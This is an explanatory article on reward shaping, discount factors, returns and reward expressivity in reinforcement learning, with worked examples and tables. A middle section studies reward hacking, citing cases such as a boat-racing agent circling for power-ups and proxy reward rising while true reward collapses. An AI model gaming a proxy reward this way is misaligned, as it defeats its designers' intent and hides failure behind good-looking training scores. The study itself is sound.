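# Reward shaping and discounted return in reinforcement learning: how rewards are tuned and what goes wrong

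## Rewards, returns and discounting: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, without being shown the right answers. An engineer writes a rule that gives the agent a number after each action, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Researchers have used the method to train game players, robot arms and, more recently, language models. The engineer chooses both the reward rule and how much weight later rewards get compared with earlier ones, and these two choices largely determine what the agent learns to do. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to the rule, usually to speed up learning. Discounting is the standard way to set the weights.

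### The loop and its formal model

At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a reward and a new state. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. The robot gets a reward of +1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery dies during a search and somebody has to rescue it.

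A Markov decision process (MDP) is the mathematical description of such a task. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action, and usually a distribution of starting states and a discount factor, explained below. In the can robot's MDP, for example, searching on a low battery leaves the battery low with probability β and runs it flat with probability 1 − β. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Two battery levels are enough for the textbook robot because, by assumption, nothing else matters. A real robot's state would probably also need to include where it had already looked.

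A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to a terminal state, such as one play of a game. Some tasks, like running a chemical plant, have no natural end, so they are not divided into episodes.

### The return, worked by hand

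The quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected return. The return from time t is the sum of all later rewards, each weighted by how long it takes to arrive:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏ Rₜ₊ₖ₊₁, with k running from 0 upwards.

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, and the third counts γ² times as much. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, and all rewards count equally when γ = 1, however late they arrive.

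In a three-step episode with rewards 0, 0 and 10, the returns are easiest to compute backwards, because each return is the next reward plus γ times the return that follows: Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁.

| γ | Return before the third action | Before the second | Before the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |

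Suppose the agent could instead take a reward of 6 at the first step and end the episode there. At γ = 0.9, the best policy continues to the reward of 10, which is worth 8.1 from the start. At γ = 0.5, the 10 is worth only 2.5, so changing the discount weights makes taking the 6 the best policy even though the rewards are the same.

In the top row of the table, where γ = 1, the return would still be 10 if the reward came after three thousand steps. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a maze robot that earns +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and that doesn't improve however long it trains. Every policy that eventually escapes earns 1, so escaping faster doesn't increase the return.

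Tasks without an end need a γ below 1 for a different reason. A reward of +1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, and infinite returns can't be used to rank policies. With discounting, the same rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Engineers also treat 1/(1 − γ) as the agent's effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead it takes into account.

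### Value functions and the Bellman equation

The return describes one run, but to choose well, an agent needs to know what return to expect. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate this in some form. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows policy π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Many agents choose actions by comparing action values.

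The backward step from the worked example carries over to values. In words: the value of a state equals the reward that the agent can expect on the next step, plus γ times the value of the state where it can expect to land. In symbols this is the Bellman equation,

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ],

where the inner sum runs over every possible next state s′ and reward r, and p is the probability of that pair.

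A small grid from the same textbook chapter lets readers check the equation by hand. The agent moves north, south, east or west at random, γ is 0.9, and ordinary moves give no reward. The centre cell has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. The neighbours' average is 0.75, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 0.675, which rounds to 0.7. Leaving one special cell gives a reward of +10, but that cell's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands on the bottom edge of the grid, where random moves often hit the wall and each hit gives a reward of −1. The cell where it lands has a value of −1.3, so the special cell's value is 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) = 8.83, which rounds to 8.8.

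### Why sparse reward makes learning slow

All of this defines what the agent should maximise, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can find out how. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of robot manipulation tasks that register success only after a full sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. A reward given this rarely is called sparse, while a dense reward is given on most steps.

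An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it seldom reaches a distant goal. Suppose the goal is ten moves away, each state offers four actions, and only one sequence of moves leads there. A random policy then succeeds about once in a million episodes (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Until the first success, every return is zero, so the agent cannot learn which actions are better.

One success doesn't teach the agent much either, because it still has to work out which of its moves deserved the credit. Marvin Minsky described this credit-assignment problem in 1961. Suppose a learner keeps a table of state values, all starting at zero, and updates each one from the value of the next state as it goes. The first success raises only the value of the last state before the goal, the second also raises the value of the state before that, and the value of a starting state ten moves from the goal doesn't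 change until the tenth success. A learner can instead credit every state in the episode with the full return the learner received. This changes the starting state's value after the first success, but it also credits pointless detours, and it takes many episodes for the averages to distinguish them from the moves that mattered.

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent along the way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the new reward as r′ = r + F, where r is the task reward and F is the shaping reward, which encodes the designer's prior beliefs about which states are good. In the ten-move example, F might be a small reward for each move that brings the agent closer to the goal. The agent then gets useful information from its first episode and receives credit for a good move immediately.

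Adding F can change which behaviour is best. The overview gives the example of a soccer agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. F can be built from a potential function, which gives each state a score, in a way that keeps the best policies the same, but many shaping rewards in use don't have that form. Bahrpeyma describes the standard arrangement as one in which the agent trains on the sum of the two rewards while people judge it on the task reward alone. F is there to help the agent learn the task, but the agent may learn only how to collect F.

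### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Peterson traces the practice to a day in 1943 when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students, on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill, taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball with its beak. In Skinner's earlier and better-known experiments, in which rats pressed levers, the apparatus delivered all the consequences, so no one shaped the behavior by hand. The word first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals", as *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, a study of shaping with zoo animals, also reports.

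Skinner's recipe for teaching a dog to hold its head high shows the method. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it. Once the dog does this often, the trainer raises the line and rewards only the higher movement. In 1952 *LOOK* magazine challenged Skinner to prove that it worked, and by Peterson's account he had a Dalmatian called Agnes running up a wall within twenty minutes. (Peterson adds that he was lucky in the breed, since Dalmatians jump anyway.)

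Engineers kept the idea of rewarding partial progress but usually dropped the practice of raising the standard as the learner improves. Skinner's trainer watches the animal and stops rewarding the easier version of a behavior once the animal has mastered it. In the classical engineering form, the designer writes the shaping reward F before training and leaves it fixed, so the same partial progress earns as much at the end of training as at the start. Some newer methods revise F during training, which is closer to what Skinner did, but the classical guarantees assume a fixed F and don't automatically apply to these methods.

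The term "reward shaping" is also used more loosely than the formula suggests. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) treats it as the most common name for reward design methods in general. Bahrpeyma uses it only for adding a term to the existing reward, not for replacing it. The narrower sense is more useful because the standard mathematical results apply directly only to it.

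### The objective, the proxy and the learned behaviour

The task reward often differs from the intended objective, which is what the designer wants, though so far we have treated them as the same. The intended objective may be a clean house or a helpful answer, and nobody knows how to write either down completely as a function. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that training has no direct access to the true reward and has to use a proxy reward. Either a designer writes the proxy by hand, or an algorithm infers it from human feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent.

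The behaviour an agent learns can differ from the best policy for the proxy, because training often stops well short of that policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, on which a better-optimised agent discovered a cartwheeling gait. The gait beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. A proxy can therefore look harmless for years because no agent has been good enough to find its flaw.

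Reward hacking means earning high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended objective. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Reward hacking differs from ordinary failure to learn, where the proxy reward is also low.

Skalse and colleagues make the idea exact by comparing how two reward functions rank policies. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values cleaning those two rooms twice as much. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists,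 so the proxy is not hackable.

The second proxy is safe only if the robot never chooses at random. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the true reward and the proxy. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner on average but scores 0.5 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

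The theorem means that the definition covers nearly every proxy anyone would use, including ones that work well in practice. Meeting the definition shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but not whether training will find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical test, which compares a policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. It counts the policy as reward hacking if optimising the proxy has left its true reward below that of the base policy. The result therefore depends on the choice of base policy, and a policy that falls far short of what the designer hoped for does not count as reward hacking if it still beats the base.

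*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead defines hacking at the level of single actions, as the existence of a state and action for which the proxy reward is far higher than the true reward. This seems the weakest of the three definitions. Adding 100 to every reward in a task that never ends would meet it for every state and action, but would raise the value of every state by the same amount and so change no decisions.

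The comparison with a base policy most closely matches how the problem appears in training. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe a pattern from that work and from earlier experiments with learned rewards, in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first. The true reward then collapses, sometimes suddenly, while the proxy keeps rising, so a training log that records only the proxy shows steady progress throughout.

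## Stating the task as a reward: what to pay for and when an episode ends

Before adding any shaping reward, a designer has to turn the intended objective into a task reward. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most studies use benchmarks with ready-made rewards, whereas in a real application the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds. Some objectives can't be expressed as a reward function. For the rest, the designer has to decide which events to reward and what ends an episode.

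### Which goals a reward can express

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal received over time. If it is true, a designer who can't get the right behaviour hasn't found the right reward yet. Otherwise, some tasks need a different kind of method.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, go further and propose that maximising reward in a rich enough environment would produce intelligence. In their example, a squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. They focus on the abilities an agent develops while pursuing a goal, and assume that someone has already expressed that goal as a reward.

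That isn't always possible, even in tiny tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which acceptable behaviour means taking each action in exactly one of the states. Imagine a robot that patrols two doors in turn and can lock or unlock the door it is at. The owner wants exactly one door locked and doesn't care which. The state records only where the robot is, and the reward is Markov, meaning it depends on the current step and not on earlier ones. Suppose that over a whole run, locking door A earns the robot *a* more than unlocking it, and locking door B earns *b* more.

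| Policy | Acceptable? | Return, compared with unlocking both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlock both | No | 0 |
| Lock only A | Yes | a |
| Lock only B | Yes | b |
| Lock both | No | a + b |

The two acceptable policies beat unlocking both doors only if *a* and *b* are positive. But then locking both doors earns *a* + *b*, more than either acceptable policy, so no values of *a* and *b* work. Expanding the state to include whether the other door is locked solves the problem, because the designer can then reward having exactly one door locked.

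Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that, given a finite environment with known rules, either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes how often each policy visits each state, then uses linear programming to search for a reward under which the acceptable policies beat every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. They tested it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

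For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a reward that makes that policy the best one. But training may never reach that policy, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. By this standard, most tasks in three broad classes have no suitable reward.

Tasks with several objectives are probably the most common of these. Suppose a hospital robot delivers supplies to two wards, and the hospital wants the worse-served ward to get as many deliveries as possible. Serving only ward A gives 10 deliveries to A and none to B, and serving only ward B gives the reverse. A robot that picks a ward at random each morning averages 5 deliveries to each, which the hospital prefers. If a single reward gives one amount for each delivery to A and another for each delivery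 to B, the random policy earns exactly the average of what the other two earn, so it can't rank above both. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can combine objectives only through weighted sums like this. Apart from degenerate cases, it can't express strict priorities or the aim of maximising one quantity while keeping another above a threshold.

Risk aversion causes a different problem. Many people would prefer a guaranteed 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can reproduce such a function across all possible runs when γ is at least 0.5, which covers almost all practical settings. This is because a cautious agent's choice can depend on the reward it has already received. Suppose an agent first gets 0 or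 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2. An agent that cares enough about certainty chooses the opposite of what it got first, so that its total is always 1, but it has to remember the first reward to do this.

The remaining class concerns what an agent could do, as in the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer can write a reward for this in any one environment by listing every state from which the agent can't return and penalising the agent for entering one. The list will be wrong in the next environment, and making it requires detailed knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning is supposed to do without.

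Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a reward can express. They start from a designer's preferences between histories, which are complete records of what happened, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their five conditions come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

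- The designer can compare any two lotteries, although the answer may be that they are equally good.
- Preferences never run in a circle.
- If the designer prefers an apple to a banana, then a coin flip between an apple and chocolate is better than the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

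Preferences that meet these conditions give every history a number, its utility *u*. The designer could then pay the agent the change in *u* after each step, but calculating it might require a memory of everything that had happened so far. The fifth condition removes this need. It requires that putting the same step *t* in front of two different futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) that depends only on *t*. A Markov reward matches the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold, and then

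u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

This is the backward calculation of the return from the previous section, except that the discount factor can now vary from step to step.

The conditions also help show which failures a designer can repair. The two-door task breaks only the fifth condition, because the right action at door B depends on what the robot did at door A. Adding that earlier action to the state fixes the problem. The same repair works for the agent that has to remember its first payment. It doesn't work for goals that limit an average, such as maximising deliveries while keeping the average number of collisions below a threshold. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can break the coin-flip condition, so even a reward that depends on the whole history can't express them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies another kind of goal that a reward can't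 express, one whose parts the designer can't compare or trade off against each other. For example, no single reward can represent the preferences of a designer who thinks that no gain in speed could make up for any added risk of injury.

Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk-averse utilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes their broader view that methods built for several objectives or for risk only solve special cases. The theorems support Silver and colleagues on weighted combinations. On risk, the answer depends on whether the reward can use the whole history, as their definition of an environment allows, or only the current step, as a Markov reward does. Their critics have the stronger argument when the objective includes a limit or a worst case, as many practical objectives do. For these tasks,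 Skalse and Abate recommend algorithms that handle several rewards separately, since no amount of reward shaping will be enough.

### Paying for results or paying for means

When a goal can be expressed as a reward, the designer can reward either the result itself or the things that usually lead to it. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, received 0 until the last move of each game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, with no reward for capturing pieces or holding territory. Silver and colleagues credit this single goal with the program's new opening sequences and its ability to balance attack and defence. A chess program rewarded for captures might find ways to take pieces while losing the game. A designer who knows that captures usually help can instead build this knowledge into the agent's initial policy or value estimates, where later experience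 can correct it.

Rewarding only success works unusually well in Go, because every game has a clear winner and a computer can play millions of them. In robotics, such a reward is often too sparse, so designers have to balance ease of learning against how closely the reward matches their intent, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes.

A reward for completing a task can also leave out how the designer wanted it done. In one of the study's tests, a simulated care robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. In walking, how the robot moves is most of what the designer wants, and the designer has to approximate it with quantities that a simulator can measure, such as forward speed. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots,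 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward, and the study's two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote policies by hand that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as high.

The care robot's reward needed a penalty for force. Unlike a reward for moving the arm in a particular way, such a penalty discourages a specific harm and leaves the agent free to find its own method. For example, a pick-and-place robot can earn +1 for each object it places and lose a little at each step for jerky movement. The designer still has to anticipate the harm and keep the penalty small enough that standing still doesn't become the best policy.

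### When the best training reward differs from the designer's measure

The advice to pay for results assumes that an agent learns best from the designer's own measure of success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drop this assumption by separating the two. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole history and expresses what the designer wants, while a reward function r is what the agent learns from. For an agent A and a range of environments, the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

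r*(A) = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the history that A produces when it learns from r in an environment drawn at random. The idea comes from evolution. Animals can't observe how many descendants they will have, so natural selection gave them rewards for things like food and play that tended to go along with reproductive success.

Their experiment takes place in a grid of 36 cells, which barriers divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their locations differ from one run to the next. The agent's fitness goes up by 1 for each step on which it isn't hungry, and eating keeps hunger away for only one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed number to each combination of hunger and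 thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

| | Hungry | Not hungry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thirsty | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| Not thirsty | −0.01 | 0.5 |

Thirst lowers the agent's reward by an extra 0.04 per step while the agent is hungry, which is nearly all the time. Fitness doesn't count thirst, yet every reward function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst. The penalty probably helps because it teaches the agent the value of water directly, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from meals many steps later. Fitness was highly sensitive to the size of the penalty, peaking at 0.04 and falling on either side. If the penalty is too large, the agent spends its time drinking instead of eating.

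The simplest reward, which was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the agent didn't explore enough. Its value estimates start close to zero, so if each hungry step gives a small negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it tries the untried ones next. A reward that is never negative doesn't have this effect.

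These results apply to a learner with limited time. With unlimited experience, the algorithm in the experiment would converge on the best policy for any reward, so it would no longer need the thirst penalty to make up for slow learning. The optimal reward also depends on the agent, so changing the learning algorithm could mean repeating the search, and trying thousands of rewards is practical only in a very small world. The designer still has to write down F, and if F leaves out something important, the search will find a reward that effectively produces the wrong behaviour.

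### How the reward per step interacts with the end of an episode

In the equation from Bowling and colleagues, ending an episode means setting γ(t) to 0, so later rewards don't count. The agent therefore gains by ending the episode if the total reward it expects from continuing is negative, and loses by ending it if that total is positive. This makes the rule for ending an episode part of the reward, even when the designer thinks of it as a technical detail.

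A common design subtracts 1 at every step to encourage speed. Suppose the agent can reach a goal 20 steps away that pays 10, or fall into a pit two steps away that costs 5, and either one ends the episode. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Reward per step | Return for reaching the goal | Return for jumping into the pit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | −5 |
| −0.5 | 10 − 10 = 0 | −5 − 1 = −6 |
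| −1 | 10 − 20 = −10 | −5 − 2 = −7 |

At −1 per step, the best policy is to jump into the pit. Heading for the goal becomes better once the step penalty falls below about 0.83, where both routes return −6.7. The designer could keep the step penalty at 1 and raise the goal reward above 13 or the pit penalty above 8, but an agent that started further from the goal would jump again. A more general solution is to use the discount factor to set the pit penalty. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step forever adds up to −100, so a pit penalty above 100 makes jumping always worse than carrying on. Another option is to send the agent back to the start after a fall without ending the episode, so that falling only wastes time.

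A positive reward per step has the opposite effect. At +1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted return from staying alive forever is 100. If reaching the goal ends the episode and gives a reward of B, the agent loses all later step rewards by finishing, so B has to exceed 100 for it to finish. The distance to the goal makes no difference, because the agent collects the same rewards on the way whether or not it takes the last step. With γ still at 0.99, a reward of 0.01 per step lowers the threshold to 1, but at γ = 0.999 and +1 per step it is 1,000. Raising the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted can therefore cause an agent that used to finish its task to wait beside the goal instead.

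A survival bonus is the right choice when survival is the task. In a classic control problem, the agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright and gets +1 for every step until the pole falls. A reward of −1 on failure and 0 otherwise also works if γ is below 1, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a later failure. At γ = 0.99, a fall after 10 steps is worth about −0.90 at the start, and a fall after 100 steps about −0.37. But if the reward were −1 at every step, the best policy would be to drop the pole at once.

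Designers of walking robots often end an episode as soon as the robot falls, which saves time on runs that have already failed. If the robot receives +1 per step at γ = 0.99, falling reduces its discounted return by up to 100, although the reward function contains no penalty for falling. If the robot instead receives −1 per step, for example as a penalty for energy use, falling increases its return because ending the episode avoids the remaining penalties.

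Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook has a well-known example of both effects, a grid of four columns and three rows with a goal in the top right corner that gives a reward of +1 and a fire directly below it that gives −1. Reaching either one ends the episode. When the penalty per step is large enough, the best policy is to head for the nearest exit, even if that is the fire. When each step gives a positive reward, the best policy is to avoid both exits forever. To check the first case, suppose moves always succeed and the agent starts in the cell below the fire, four moves from the goal and one from the fire. At −1 per step, the return is 1 − 4 = −3 for going to the goal and −1 − 1 = −2 for going to the fire, so the agent chooses the fire. At −0.1 per step, the returns are 0.6 and −1.1, so it chooses the goal.

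Abel and colleagues used the same grid with no reward per step and a 35% chance that a move would slip sideways. They wanted a careful agent that, when next to the fire, would never aim a move along the fire's edge and would rely on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, agents that learned from the usual +1 and −1 came close to this behaviour but settled on slightly different policies. Agents learned the intended behaviour quickly from a reward that the linear-programming algorithm had designed for it.

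## How the discount factor weighs the near future against the far future

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 may cause an agent that used to finish its task to start waiting beside the goal, even though the rewards stay the same. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, like the rewards. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) takes the same view and warns against confusing γ with the time between a robot's measurements. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, argues that γ should ideally come from the task. It adds that lowering γ usually makes neural network training more stable, even when the objective involves no discounting. Lowering γ for stability may still change which policy is best.

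Sometimes the change is useful. The maze robot that earned +1 for escaping had no reason to hurry at γ = 1, but any γ below 1 makes an early escape worth more than a late one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same effect to get correct answers from language models with shorter reasoning.

### Horizon and half-life

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), equals the discounted return from a reward of 1 at every step forever. That return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and multiplying it by γ gives the same series without the first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the return is 100, which is what an agent would collect in 100 steps without discounting.

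Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, rewards 100 or more steps away have 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the total weight. The half-life, the delay h at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one, is often easier to interpret. Solving γʰ = 0.5 gives h = ln 0.5 / ln γ.

Terminology varies between authors. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses "effective horizon" for the half-life and "quasi-horizon" for 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 these are 13.5 and 20 steps, and he remarks that an agent with this discount factor can't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the horizon as the number of steps after which only a chosen small fraction ε of the weight remains. For ε = 1% and γ = 0.99, this is 459 steps.

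An agent with discount factor γ can take a reward of +1 now or get +10 after n more steps. Waiting is better if 10γⁿ > 1, which means n < ln 10 / (−ln γ).

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Longest wait for +10 instead of +1 now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | about 22 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | about 229 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | about 2,301 steps |

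Doubling the later reward extends the longest worthwhile wait by only one half-life. At γ = 0.99, when the alternative is an immediate reward of 1, a reward of 1,000 justifies a wait of 687 steps, only three times as long as a reward of 10 does. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the wait about ten times as long. Increasing the goal reward is therefore a weak remedy for an agent that ignores a distant goal.

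No single γ below 1 is high enough for every task. Hutter notes that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that for any horizon, some task needs a longer one.

### Small gains now, large losses later

Discounting shrinks penalties as well as rewards. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000 that comes 1,000 steps from now is weighted by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043, and counts as a loss of about 0.04 now. The agent will accept it in exchange for an immediate gain of 0.05. At γ = 0.999, the same loss counts as about 368, so the agent will reject the trade.

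Suppose the agent gets this offer at every step. Each acceptance adds slightly less than 0.007 to its return, so always accepting is worth about 0.68 from the start and always refusing is worth 0. From step 1,001 on, an agent that always accepts gains 0.05 and loses 1,000 at every step. It still has no reason to stop, because each loss comes from an offer it accepted 1,000 steps earlier, and refusing the current offer would only prevent a loss 1,000 steps later.

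This problem may not appear in the training log. If the designer stops each episode after 500 steps, the losses never occur in training, and the policy that accepts every offer scores higher. Increasing the penalty works only if the designer accounts for the delay. At γ = 0.99, a penalty due in 1,000 steps must exceed about 23,000 to outweigh an immediate gain of 1.

### Steps and seconds

The half-life is a number of steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99, it is 6.9 seconds for a robot that acts 10 times a second and 0.69 seconds for one that acts 100 times a second. Switching from the slower rate to the faster one without changing γ therefore makes the robot ten times more short-sighted. A published value of γ means little without the step length.

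The correction is to fix the discount per second and raise it to the power of the step length δt to get the discount per step. The slower robot's γ is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 per second, so the faster robot needs 0.904 to the power 0.01, or about 0.999 per step. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) rescales γ this way even for the comparison agents that get no other adjustment, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness".

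Rewards that arrive at every step also need rescaling when γ changes. In the earlier example of an agent that earns +1 per step, moving from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 raises the goal reward needed for it to finish from 100 to about 1,000. Multiplying the step reward by 0.1 brings that threshold back to about 100, so the one-off goal reward can stay the same.

*An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the standard return gives full weight to the first reward, although that reward arrives one step after the action. With a fixed step length and a fixed γ, this multiplies every return by the same factor, so it changes no decisions. That isn't guaranteed when γ varies from step to step.

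### When the best choice switches more than once

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes two small environments in which the agent chooses between a left and a right branch. In one of them, the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10, and the right branch leads to a later reward worth 200γ⁴ at the start. As γ rises, the agent switches once from the left branch to the right, at a value slightly below 0.5.

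In their other environment, the "hazard fork", the left branch again gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in successive steps, so its discounted return is 50γ − 50γ².

| γ | Left branch | Right branch | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
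| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Left |

The agent's choice switches at γ = 0.276 and again at γ = 0.724. A very short-sighted agent goes left because it hardly counts the 50. A moderately patient agent counts the 50 but too little of the loss that follows, while a patient one gives proper weight to both and goes left again. Someone who tested only γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 would see the same behaviour twice and might conclude that γ didn't matter.

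Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, show that there is no limit to how many times the best policy can switch as the discount factor γ changes. For any even number of chosen discount factors, they construct a task with two policies in which the best policy changes at exactly those values. One action gives an immediate reward of 1, and the other leads through a chain of rewards. The value of the chain is a polynomial in γ, and the designer can pick its coefficients so that it crosses 1 at the chosen discount factors.

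### Blackwell optimality

In a task with finitely many states and actions, the switching eventually stops. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a task always has at least one policy that is best for every γ from some point up to, but not including, 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. In the hazard fork, going left is Blackwell optimal because it is best for every γ above 0.724.

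The proof uses the Bellman equation, which for a fixed policy is a set of linear equations. Solving them gives the policy's value as one polynomial in γ divided by another, so the values of two policies are either identical for every γ or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies to compare, their order stops changing once γ passes some point below 1. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, describe the range from 0 to 1 as divided into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy.

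Blackwell optimality is appealing when a task has no natural discount factor, because the designer doesn't have to justify a particular number. A Blackwell-optimal policy also earns the highest possible average reward per step, the usual alternative to discounting, but a policy that earns the highest average isn't necessarily Blackwell optimal. For example, if both branches of the hazard fork lead to an endless string of zeros, both have an average reward of zero, so that measure doesn't distinguish between them.

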